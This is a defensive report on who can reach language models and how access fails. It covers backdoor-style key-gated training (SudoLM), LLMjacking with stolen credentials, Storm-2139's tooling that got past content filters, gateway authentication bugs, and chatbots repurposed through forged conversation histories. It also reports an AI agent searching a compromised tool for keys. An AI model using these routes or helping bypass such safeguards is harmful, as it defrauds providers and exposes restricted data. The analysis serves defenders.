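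A follow-up, *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a more careful geometric way of merging adapters would reduce interference, and found no consistent benefit. The merged adapters scored about 0.61 on the same index, which is disappointing by either group's standard. Jayaraman and colleagues want a score near 1, as a sign of clean separation, while Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as a privacy weakness, because it indicates a detectable trace of the training data. The merged Llama adapters also scored only about 0.005 out of 1 on SimpleQA, so they had little useful knowledge to separate. The paper recommends the method for combining fields of knowledge, not for strict isolation.

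In a simpler solution from Microsoft, Bhatt and colleagues give a user a fine-tuned model only if that user is allowed to read every document used to tune it. An ordinary endpoint check is then enough, because everyone it admits already has permission to read all the training documents.

Choosing the training documents is difficult. A model for the whole insurer could learn only from files open to everyone, while a model trained on every fraud file might have no permitted users. Ideally, every user in a group may read every document in it, and the group contains as many user-document pairs as possible. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues take each distinct access list, collect the documents that everyone on it may read, and add any other users who may read all of those documents. They then choose the resulting group with the most user-document pairs.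 Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for companies that fine-tune models on their own data.

IBM has also described adapters for business use. In *Secure LLM inference*, Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues combine them with routing based on the company's policies and the user's role. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) keeps the knowledge for each level of access, such as full disclosure or masked details, in a separate adapter, but it relies on a small trained router to choose between them by recognizing a key in the request.

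### Training a model to require a key

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) left restricted and public knowledge in the same weights. It trained the model to answer restricted questions only when the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message, contained a secret key, which was a meaningless string of ten random tokens. The key worked like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour and is more often used for attacks.

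The training data contained pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a medical question with the key, the preferred answer was detailed and the rejected one was a refusal. Without the key, the preference was reversed. For public questions, the model learned to prefer a helpful answer. The method, direct preference optimization, reduces this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(*β*[*s*(preferred) − *s*(rejected)])

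Here *s* is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Since the key reverses the preference for restricted questions, the model learns to associate the key with the detailed answer.

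Liu and colleagues tested three Llama models on two tasks. One restricted all medical questions, and the other restricted facts about 20 of 200 invented authors. Accuracy was at least 99.7% on the medical task and ranged from 94.75% to 98.13% on the author task. Most of the author questions were ones the model was supposed to answer, so overall accuracy could be high even if the model answered many restricted questions. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that, of 400 restricted questions asked without the key, the smaller Llama 2 model answered about 69 (roughly 17%), Llama 3 about 43 (11%) and the larger Llama 2 about 5 (1%). The same calculation gives a leak rate of less than 1% for the medical task, probably because it is easier to recognize a medical question than to remember which of many similar authors are restricted.

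The training made Llama 3 only modestly less useful. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 63.9 after the medical training and to about 61.4 after the author training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the author data had already lowered the score to 62.7. With the key, the model's medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, slightly above the 91.8 from ordinary fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues also tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length, and the models refused every restricted question. This shows that guessing the key is impractical, but it is little evidence of how the models would handle jailbreaks, which need no key. The design had only one fixed key and two levels of access. If the key leaked, the owner would presumably have to retrain the model to change the key, whereas a provider can cancel an ordinary API key on its server.

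Later work goes beyond a single password. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues) adds a subtle, user-dependent signal to each query and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal indicates permission. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compares separate classifiers that judge access with models that generate different answers for different roles, and includes tests with jailbreaks and false roles. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) makes the permission decision part of the model's reasoning. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers, which requires no training.

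None of this guarantees that the model will decide correctly. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models on database questions with formal role-based policies, comparing instructions in the prompt, a separate checking step and fine-tuning. It found that models persistently answered users they should have refused and refused users they should have answered.

### Can a learned rule make an access decision?

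Bhatt and colleagues argue that only deterministic checks can reliably protect restricted data. A deterministic check always gives the same decision for the same user, document and policy. A learned rule makes the right decision only with some probability, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer.

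This objection is strong, but deterministic rules can fail too. A database will enforce a wrong label, and a rule can check the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues, the survey team, tested a fixed filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It stopped all copying of long passages, but an attacker with three adaptive queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The filter worked as designed, but it checked only wording, so it missed facts stated in other words.

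Defenders of learned rules usually argue that they can add a layer behind a conventional check. *ARBITER* uses a model this way to supplement role-based rules. This is sound if the learned layer can only remove access. Suppose the database first excludes every file Chloe may not read, and a model then removes passages that seem too revealing. The model may make Chloe's answer worse by wrongly removing a passage, but any passage it misses comes from a file she was already allowed to read.

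SudoLM is much harder to defend in this way. A conventional check can decide who receives the key, but users without it still query weights that contain the restricted knowledge, and the learned refusal is the only barrier. The insurer should therefore not put confidential fraud files into such a model and give the whole company access to it. It could use retrieval or separate adapters instead, and add a learned filter if tests showed that the filter was useful.

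General-purpose models are harder to restrict because much of their medical or scientific knowledge comes from huge collections of text without access lists, so there is no obvious document to withhold or adapter to switch off. Liu and colleagues, who developed SudoLM, point out that training and maintaining a separate model for each kind of user is expensive. A provider that wants to give doctors fuller answers than the public may have to rely on an access rule the model learns in training, and it then needs to know how often that rule fails under determined attack.

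## Stolen and leaked credentials

An API key works for anyone who holds it, so a thief with the insurer's key passes Anthropic's check without exploiting any flaw in the check.

A stronger key would not help against theft, because a thief doesn't have to guess it. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a US federal court against people it accuses of using stolen keys, describes the keys for its Azure cloud as strings of 52 random letters and digits. Even if all the letters were lower case, there would be more than 10^80 possible keys, far too many to guess.

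The thief also gets whatever approval the owner has earned. Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, is open only to customers who meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria. Some also have approval to loosen the content filters or to stop Microsoft storing their prompts. A thief with such a customer's key would presumably benefit from those settings. The identity company Auth0 points out that if the key works with a company's own custom models, the loss goes beyond computing costs. In the insurer's case, the thief might be able to query the fraud model.

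### How credentials get out

Programmers often paste a key into their code while testing and then publish the code with the key still in it. Deleting the line later does not remove the key from the project's history. Thieves run programs that search public code for such keys. Security companies do too, so this is the best-measured kind of leak.

GitGuardian, a company that scans code for exposed credentials, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). The number of commits grew by 43%, so the rate of leaks fell slightly, from about 16 secrets per thousand commits to 15. But leaked credentials for AI services grew faster than commits, rising 81% to 1,275,105.

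GitGuardian found that commits written with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at about twice the average rate. The agent may be the cause, but its users may also be less experienced or write more programs that need keys. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and GitGuardian says the human factor remains critical.

These counts are of exposed credentials, not thefts, but many of the credentials stay usable for a long time. According to Security Ledger (2026), GitGuardian rechecked credentials it had first found in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in early 2026. Companies hesitate to cancel a key when they are unsure which systems depend on it.

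Malware steals credentials that nobody has published. One type, the infostealer, copies saved passwords, browser sessions and configuration files from an infected computer. *Signing in without actually signing in* (2026), by the identity company Okta, examines a batch of stolen data that criminals gave away on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026, to advertise their paid subscriptions. The data came from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. The owner of one machine had downloaded a doctored copy of a strategy game.

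| Provider | Session tokens found | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor (a coding tool) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held session tokens related to AI. This is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related, because Google uses one login for all its services, from email to its Gemini models. Microsoft and Amazon do the same. The Anthropic row, which covers about 7% of the machines, better indicates how often malware picks up access to a model provider specifically. OpenAI is missing from the table because it uses a different, encrypted type of token. Okta found 2,937 of that type, most from OpenAI. Even an unexpired token may fail if the provider or the user's employer has already cancelled the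 session.

The same data contained 24 API keys that still worked, roughly one for every 245 machines. They were for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter (a service that gives access to many companies' models). The data was only a single free sample, and a buyer can put a working key straight into a program.

Criminals also use the demand for AI tools to spread the malware. The security firm Expel reports that the malware families it saw most in the first quarter of 2026 relied on this demand, with browser extensions as one route (Scholes, 2026, *How AI is reshaping the threat landscape*). *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted. Are You Protected?* (JetStream Security, 2026) describes an attack that starts when an employee asks Google's AI how to update Claude's command-line tools and ends with a program that steals the company's model keys. On May 7, 2026, only 3 of 93 antivirus products flagged that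 program as suspicious.

In phishing, the attacker sets up a fake login page and collects the password that the victim types, which requires no malware on the victim's computer. If the page relays everything to the real site in real time, the attacker can also capture the one-time code and the session token that the site then issues.

The remaining route is to break into a company's servers, where an intruder may find credentials for the company's whole cloud account, including access to its models. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, calls the tools that companies use to build AI applications a "credential warehouse" because a single installation can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS. She describes an extortion attack in which an AI agent broke into one of these tools, Langflow, and searched it for such keys.

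### LLMjacking since 2024

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to access AI models. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, reported that attackers had entered a system through an old flaw in Laravel, a web framework, and stolen its cloud credentials. They then tried to use Claude models through the victim's account. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Mistral and the big cloud companies.

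The attackers quietly tested whether an account had access by sending requests that were bound to fail and checking the type of error. Developers use the same differences between errors to find faults. The attackers also checked whether the victim was recording prompts. Brucato found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that forwards other people's requests, in this case using a pool of stolen credentials. Such a proxy would let customers pay for access without seeing a key. He inferred that the attackers meant to sell access, though he had not observed a sale.

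His report is best known for an estimate that an attack could cost the victim $46,000 a day. Brucato assumed that the attackers would use Claude 2 at the highest rate AWS allowed, 500,000 tokens a minute, in four regions at once. With equal amounts of input and output, the average price was $0.016 per thousand tokens:

(500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

This figure is therefore an upper limit for one model at 2024 prices, and nobody had received such a bill. Sysdig's own *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes it as a modelled worst case, but other sources often repeat it without that qualification.

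Actual bills have since reached the same order of magnitude or more. Okta lists three recent ones: nearly $1 million for one organization, $600,000 in AI credits for a company whose API key was stolen, and $25,000 for a software architect. Okta does not say how many days each bill covers, so they cannot be used to check the daily estimate.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that requests rose tenfold during July 2024 and that the number of network addresses taking part in attacks doubled over the first half of that year. According to Clark, an organized black market existed by 2025, and its proxies handled billions of stolen tokens (here, units of text). Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026) adds that attackers had begun trying to switch on models the victim had never used. She also describes an intrusion in which the attacker gained administrator rights in eight minutes, then turned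 to the models. Sysdig's newest cases also include model servers left open to the internet, which attackers can use without a credential.

Sysdig is also said to have reported a 376% rise in credential theft, but the figure does not appear in any of the company's three 2026 articles (Morin in February, Clark in June, and Morin in July). Without a definition of what was counted and over which period, it is not worth relying on. The GitGuardian and Okta counts are narrower, but it is clear what they measure.

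CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reported the clearest recent case. In May 2026 an attacker used a long-lived access key to get into a company's cloud account and found the AI models blocked. The attacker obtained temporary credentials and raised their permissions (Shivam, 2026, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*). According to SiliconANGLE, they reached administrator level and then submitted the intended-use form that the cloud provider requires before it unlocks the models. Brucato had warned two years earlier that such forms only slow attackers down and should not count as a security mechanism.

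The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limits slowed them. The requests varied in length and went to several models and regions, and CrowdStrike took this as a sign that many came from the attacker's paying customers. The attacker also sent small test requests in between to check that the service was still up.

### The Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. That December, it sued the group responsible, which it calls Storm-2139, in Virginia. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft also asked the court to let it seize the group's infrastructure. The court unsealed the case in January 2025, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

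The amended complaint of February 2025 names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and also covers unnamed users of the service. Microsoft dropped its claims against one person in Illinois for the time being, to avoid complicating possible criminal proceedings. Information Security Buzz describes the group as creators who built the tools, providers who distributed them and users who made the images. The account below is Microsoft's and has not been tested at trial.

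The keys came from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft does not know exactly how the group got all of them. It alleges systematic theft and says that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in stolen data. Microsoft also explains in its complaint how keys leak through public code, but it does not claim that these keys leaked that way.

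A user typed a description of an image into a simple application. The application sent it to a reverse proxy, apparently the same open-source program that Brucato had found, and the proxy passed it to Azure with a stolen key and the victim's other account details. Azure generated the picture, and the proxy saved a copy and returned it to the user. The application also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts for safety, and it reported when a filter had rejected a prompt, which helped the group work out how to get past the filters. Microsoft says the users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

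The defendants in Microsoft's lawsuit used valid keys to pass authentication. The complaint accuses them of bypassing Microsoft's "authentication gates", which may be a fair legal description, and its claims include computer fraud, racketeering and trespass. The group did need specially written software to defeat a separate control, the content filters.

The complaint also shows that Azure customers could have used temporary tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, which are safer than API keys. Microsoft recommends Entra for serious work, but keys are the default for most Azure services, so it is hard to put all the blame on customers for keeping them.

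### Which theft each defence stops

Secret scanning searches code for strings that look like credentials. If it runs before the code is published, it prevents the leak. After publication, it can only warn the owner, who still has to cancel the key. Owners probably often don't, since 64% of old credentials still worked. Scanning code also doesn't help when malware steals a session token from a browser.

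Short-lived tokens work well against thieves who obtain them after a delay. A token that lasts an hour will usually have expired by the time a thief finds it in public code or buys it in a batch of stolen data. Short-lived tokens protect less against an intruder already inside the company's system, who can use them at once. At Brucato's worst-case rate, an hour of access would cost the victim $1,920. Many applications also keep a longer-lived refresh token, which they exchange for new short-lived ones, and Okta warns that malware can steal that too. It recommends storing refresh tokens in the system's keychain or a password manager rather than in ordinary files.

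Narrow permissions, or scopes, can stop a thief who has the summary program's key from using the fraud model, but this protection depends on who can change the scopes. In CrowdStrike's case, the restrictions stopped the attacker at first, but the compromised identity could be used to gain wider permissions.

Network restrictions make a stolen key useless outside a list of permitted addresses. They would stop a stranger who copied the insurer's key from GitHub, and Okta notes that they also prevent attackers from reusing a stolen session from elsewhere. But an attacker who has broken into one of the insurer's servers can still send requests from a permitted address. Staff who travel or work from home connect from changing addresses, so the method suits programs on fixed servers better than people.

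For human users, a promising alternative is to tie the session to the device. With Device-Bound Session Credentials, the browser has to prove that it holds a private key stored on the original computer, so a copied token does not work on another machine. Chrome has supported this on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but each website also has to add support. Google had earlier tried encrypting sensitive browser data, but malware developers found ways round it. The new method offers little protection while malware is still running on the victim's computer, because the malware could send its requests from there.

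Phishing-resistant login protects only the sign-in itself. The most common form is the passkey, a private key on the user's device that works only with the genuine website, so a fake page gets nothing it can reuse. But malware can steal the session token after the user has logged in. Using an API key involves no login at all, so a company could give every employee a passkey and still leak its API keys through GitHub.

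Spending caps limit the bill, which is a large part of the harm in LLMjacking, but they don't prevent theft. A $500 cap would stop Brucato's worst case, which works out at $32 a minute, after about 16 minutes. It would also stop the owner's program. If the insurer has one monthly cap for everything and a thief uses it up on the 3rd, the claims department has no summaries until someone raises the cap or the month ends. Separate caps for each key reduce this problem. A cap also makes little difference to someone who needs only a handful of requests to get a few harmful images or look at confidential data.

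If the insurer could adopt only two of these measures, the evidence favours replacing permanent keys with short-lived tokens and setting caps on any keys that remain. Short-lived tokens address the leaks researchers find most often, and caps work however the thief got in.

### Why abuse looks like normal use

When other defences fail, anomaly alerts warn the owner that use of an account has departed from its usual pattern. Misuse is hard to detect this way because calls to a model look much alike. Sysdig's researchers, quoted by MSSP Alert, contrast this with cryptocurrency mining on stolen computers, which puts a recognizable load on the processor. With a language model "there is only one behavior — a call to the LLM", and legitimate users differ greatly in how many calls they make.

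Alerts based on request volume detect theft better on quiet accounts than on busy ones. Suppose the insurer's chatbot makes an average of 20,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the insurer sets an alert at 26,000, three standard deviations above the average. A thief who adds 500 requests a day will almost never trigger it. With a hundred keys stolen from similar companies, the thief could send 50,000 requests a day without being noticed at any of them. The same 500 requests would be obvious on the account of a programmer who normally makes 50 a day.

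Thieves who make many calls are easier to catch. Sysdig saw one burst of 80,000 calls in three hours, which cost the victim between $24,000 and $30,000, whereas a single user might make 500 to 1,000 calls a day. Defenders still need to respond quickly, because an attacker can do a lot within minutes. In the case CrowdStrike reported, the attacker sent 200,000 requests in the first two minutes. Sysdig's target for responding to a cloud attack is five seconds to detect it, five minutes to assess it and five minutes to act.

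Other signs can help when volume does not. Shivam lists unfamiliar regions, models the company does not normally use, and activity outside business hours. Brucato published a detection rule for the failed requests that attackers send while testing credentials, which can catch them before they start using the models at the victim's expense. None of these signs is conclusive. A new region may mean the insurer has opened an office in Singapore, and Okta describes tools that let thieves avoid showing an unfamiliar region by sending their traffic through an address near the victim.

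Records of the prompts would reveal more, but AWS's standard activity log does not include them, and customers have to switch on a separate log to record them. That log may also deter some thieves. The developers of the proxy that Brucato found say it will not use any AWS key with such logging enabled, supposedly to protect its users' privacy. However, an insurer that switched on the log would be storing another copy of its customers' claim letters.

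Microsoft discovered Storm-2139 because of the content users were making, not because the keys looked stolen. Three of the users it sued had made nothing that appeared to break its content rules, so a content filter would have been unlikely to flag them.

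## Flaws, missing checks and weak links at third parties

An attacker may not need a stolen key if the access check is missing or faulty. Suppose the insurer runs its fraud model on its own server. The insurer may never have set up authentication, so the server answers anyone. Or the authentication may have a bug that lets some requests through without a valid key. The server may also identify an employee correctly but not check whether she is allowed to use the fraud model. Finally, a program with permission to use the model, such as a chatbot on the insurer's website, may itself be open to everyone.

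An administrator can close an open server in minutes, but fixing a bug requires a new version of the software. An open chatbot is harder to fix because the insurer wants strangers to use it.

### Model servers that ask for no credential

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, so it does not require a key. One "trivial change" to the settings opens the model to the whole internet, according to a description quoted in Briefly's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*. An engineer might make that change to use the model from a laptop at home, without realizing that everyone else can now use it too.

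The largest count of such servers comes from *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by the security company SentinelOne. SentinelOne worked with Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, and they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. According to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, the scanning lasted 293 days, and about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. If activity here means observations, the other 152,000 hosts averaged fewer than 24 each, so many were probably online only briefly.

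An earlier scan, reported in Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), found far fewer public hosts, 10,600 in September 2025. Censys checked all 65,535 ports (numbered channels on which a machine can accept connections) and found more than a quarter of the Ollama servers on a port other than the usual one. It then sent each host two harmless questions about its purpose and instructions, and about 1,500 (14%) responded to at least one.

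SentinelOne's total includes every host seen at any time in nearly ten months, and it may count a home computer more than once if its internet address changed. Censys counted only the hosts that were public when it looked. The 1,500 that answered are the best guide to how many models a stranger could have used at that moment, though some of the others may only have been slow or had no model loaded. The larger figure is a better guide to how common the mistake is.

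A stranger who finds one of these servers usually gains only free computing power, because they could have downloaded the model anyway. Exposing a private model is more serious. A fraud model trained on the insurer's old investigations might reveal parts of them to anyone who asked. SentinelOne also points out that self-hosted models lack the central monitoring of commercial services, so no provider can notice abuse and ban the caller.

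More than 48% of the hosts in SentinelOne's scan advertised tool calling, which allows a model to run code or operate other systems. An outsider could use an open model with this feature to reach the owner's other software. But the figure is based on the features that servers list, and a model that supports tools may not be connected to any.

Criminals look for open servers. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report that honeypots put online by their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. A honeypot is a decoy that looks like a real, poorly protected system and records what attackers do to it. The attackers were looking for open models and open servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data.

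Cohen and Fogel named one campaign Operation Bizarre Bazaar and call it the first publicly documented campaign to attack such endpoints systematically and sell the access. Techzine attributes it to three connected actors. They scanned the internet for open endpoints, tested which ones responded, and sold access to them.

On a companion page, Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several groups of attackers, including Bizarre Bazaar. The figure is therefore not the size of this campaign, though it is often reported that way. They also give the period as 40 days, or 875 sessions a day, whereas Techzine's average of 972 a day implies 36 days. A more important limit is that a honeypot records attempts on a decoy, so it can't show how many real servers the attackers took over. It does show that owners can't rely on an open server going unnoticed.

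An open server skips the first step of the request path, presenting a credential, and every later check that depends on knowing the caller. The owner can restore the credential check by putting a gateway that requires a key in front of the model. If only one computer needs the model, the simplest solution is to keep Ollama's default setting.

### Bugs that skip the key check

Even when a company requires a key, the software that checks it has bugs. Several of the serious bugs disclosed in 2026 were in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a company's programs use many providers' models through one address, and in Open WebUI, a chat site that an organization can run on its own servers. Each of these bugs has a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly recorded vulnerability.

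| Vulnerability | Program | What went wrong | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-49468 | LiteLLM | The key check and the rest of the program could disagree about what the caller was asking for | Before 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | LiteLLM | A failed key check could turn into an empty identity | Before 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-44555 | Open WebUI | The program checked access to an assistant but not to the model behind it | Before 0.9.0 |

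Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49468* reproduces the developers' advisory for the first LiteLLM flaw. One part of LiteLLM checks whether a request needs a key, and another carries it out. The two parts used different methods to determine which function the caller wanted. Under certain conditions, the first part could treat a request as harmless and require no key, while the second performed a protected management function.

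That mistake is dangerous in a gateway, which holds credentials for every model behind it. GitLab's advisory database rates the flaw's severity at 10, the maximum. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates it 9.5 on a newer version of the same scale, which accounts for whether an attack works only against systems configured in a particular way.

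According to the advisory, most installations were still safe. Many companies already had a web firewall, a suitably configured load balancer or a similar layer in front of LiteLLM that rejected the malformed requests, and LiteLLM's own hosted service was not vulnerable. The score therefore reflects the damage to an exposed gateway, not how many gateways were exposed. The case is also good evidence for checking requests at more than one layer, because the outer layer stopped the attack even where its owner had installed it for another purpose.

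The other LiteLLM flaw in the table affected the part of the gateway that connects callers to tools through MCP. Some tool servers do their own authentication, so LiteLLM could pass a caller's token to them to check. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), when LiteLLM's own check of the key failed, this route could replace the failure with a blank identity and let the request continue. A caller without a valid key could reach the tools, though the record does not mention access to the models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8.

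An access check fails open if the system lets callers in when the check goes wrong. A check that fails closed refuses anyone it can't identify. Failing closed is safer but causes more outages, since a fault in the key database would lock out every legitimate user. That may be acceptable for a gateway, because a company can recover from an hour-long outage more easily than from an intrusion.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* describes a similar flaw in the same part of LiteLLM, which mishandled the 401 and 403 errors that should have ended a request. It affected tool servers whose owners had set them to accept all keys, and the developers fixed it in version 1.81.16. The flaw fixed in 1.84.0 suggests that LiteLLM could still fail to enforce a refusal in another way.

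Authentication can also succeed for the wrong person. LiteLLM could save time by reusing the result of an earlier identity check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-390* (2026) explains that it stored these results under only the beginning of each token, which different tokens can share, so it could treat one caller as another. The flaw affected only deployments whose owners had turned on an optional login method, and most had not.

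### Authorization checks that miss the model

The recurring problem in Open WebUI was authorization. The program authenticated users but did not always check whether they were allowed to use the model they requested.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-44555* (2026) describes the clearest case. Open WebUI lets people build an assistant on top of an existing model by adding, for example, a name and instructions. Suppose an investigator at the insurer builds a "letter helper" on the fraud model and shares it with the engineers. When Amina, an engineer, sends it a question, the program confirms that she may use the letter helper, then sends her question to the fraud model without checking whether she may use that model. The program also failed to check whether people creating an assistant had permission to use the underlying model. OSV's *CVE-2026-44555* (2026) scores the flaw at 7.6, lower than the LiteLLM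 flaws, partly because the attacker needs an account.

Chains of agents can fail in the same way when the system checks the user's first request and then acts with its own, wider permissions.

The same error affected other routes through Open WebUI. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44556 Open WebUI*, one route accepted requests from any logged-in user and forwarded them to an outside provider without checking whether the user was allowed to use the model. The developers fixed this in version 0.9.0 as well. The provider could not have caught the error, because the requests carried the organization's own valid key.

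OSV's *CVE-2026-45365* (2026) reports that, until version 0.8.11, ordinary users had access to an internal option for skipping the model check. Later, after the developers had fixed the problem with assistants, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3601* reported that some secondary tasks also missed the check, because they called the model without the preparation that the main chat page applied to each request.

These flaws arose because Open WebUI was designed with several routes to the same models, and the developers had to remember to include the check on each one. A safer design puts the check where all the routes meet, immediately before the program calls the model. The check needs the original user's identity, and it must also allow for calls that the program makes on its own account. Exempting those calls is convenient, but users can bypass the check if they can trigger the exemption.

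LiteLLM had a more damaging version of the same omission. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) reports that the function for changing the gateway's configuration did not check whether the caller was an administrator. Any logged-in user could therefore change the configuration, so rules about individual models offered little protection.

Updating the software fixes all the flaws in the table, but a company may not know it is running an affected version, for example because an engineer installed the gateway for an experiment and forgot about it.

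### A public chatbot as a way in

A support chatbot can give strangers access to a model even when its software has no bugs. When a visitor types a question into an insurer's website, the insurer's program adds its own instructions and API key and sends everything to Claude. The visitor never sees the key. Anthropic's servers use it to authenticate the insurer correctly, confirm that the insurer may use the model and send back an answer. If the visitor asks for a computer program instead of help with a claim, the servers process that request in the same way, and the insurer pays for it.

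Soon after companies began putting language models on their websites, people found they could use the models for unrelated tasks. The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support* describes how visitors to a Chevrolet dealer's site got its assistant to write Python code. One visitor recommended the assistant as a way to avoid paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. The dealer soon restricted the bot.

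The restaurant chain Chipotle had the same problem in March 2026. Its ordering assistant, Pepper, answered complex coding questions, according to Gizmodo. A developer then worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server, which made it possible to use the bot as a free general-purpose model. Gizmodo traces Pepper to an older conversation system called Amelia, so it is not clear which model wrote the code. By March 24, Chipotle had restricted its bot, but Amazon had not restricted its shopping assistant, Rufus (CX Foundation, 2026). Earlier that month, an X user had advertised Amazon's customer support as a way to use Claude for free.

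It is debatable whether someone who uses a public insurance chatbot to write a sorting program is an intruder. The chatbot is open to everyone, so under its own rules any visitor is an authorized user. The company never meant to authorize visitors to use a general-purpose model, but its system has no separate permission for that. Usually the only barrier is an instruction to discuss only insurance, which the model has learned to follow most of the time. Filters for dangerous content are not designed to block a request for a sorting program, because it is harmless.

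Some chatbots make the instructions even easier to get around. A language model does not remember earlier messages, so the application has to send it the whole conversation each time. If the application accepts the visitor's copy of that conversation without checking it against its own records, the visitor can add things the chatbot never said. Landerer, Martinez and colleagues examined 20 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that companies add to their websites. Eight, in use on more than 1,500 sites, did not check the conversation. Three, on more than 500 sites, exposed the hidden instructions. These counts do not measure how many people exploited the flaws.

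The insurer has to solve the problem in its own application because Anthropic sees only the insurer. It can keep the conversation history on its server and run a small classifier that rejects questions unrelated to insurance. The classifier will make mistakes, so the insurer can also limit use, which doesn't require understanding the question. If each visitor may send 30 messages a day and each answer stops at 200 tokens, a visitor gets at most 6,000 tokens a day. That is plenty for asking about a claim but not much use for writing software. Someone who can pose as many visitors can get around this limit, so the insurer also needs a cap on the chatbot's total use.

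The insurer should also give the chatbot a key that works only with a cheap, ordinary model. Otherwise, everyone who visits its website could gain any special permission the insurer has earned.

### The Mythos Preview incident

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A few dozen organizations could use it for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group had been using the model without permission since the day of the announcement.

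Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces much of Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access. The group belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members look for information about unreleased models. They use bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that companies have left public. One member did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, which Bloomberg did not name, and had permission to use Anthropic models and software for that purpose. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models.

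According to Bloomberg's source, they knew the format from a breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data and whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) had reported the breach on April 2. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM. This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with software that other companies install, and it was separate from the bugs in the table. Reports that the stolen data included details of customers' secret projects were unconfirmed at the time.

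Anthropic has confirmed very little of this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

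The remaining details come from Bloomberg, and some are better supported than others. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are strong evidence that the group could use the model. The method, dates and motives come mainly from one anonymous person, who said the group only wanted to play with new models. This person said the group had asked Mythos to build simple websites, and had sent it no prompts about cybersecurity, to avoid Anthropic's attention. That may be true, but people in this position would have good reason to say so either way. The same person said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models, which would make the problem much wider than a mistake with Mythos.

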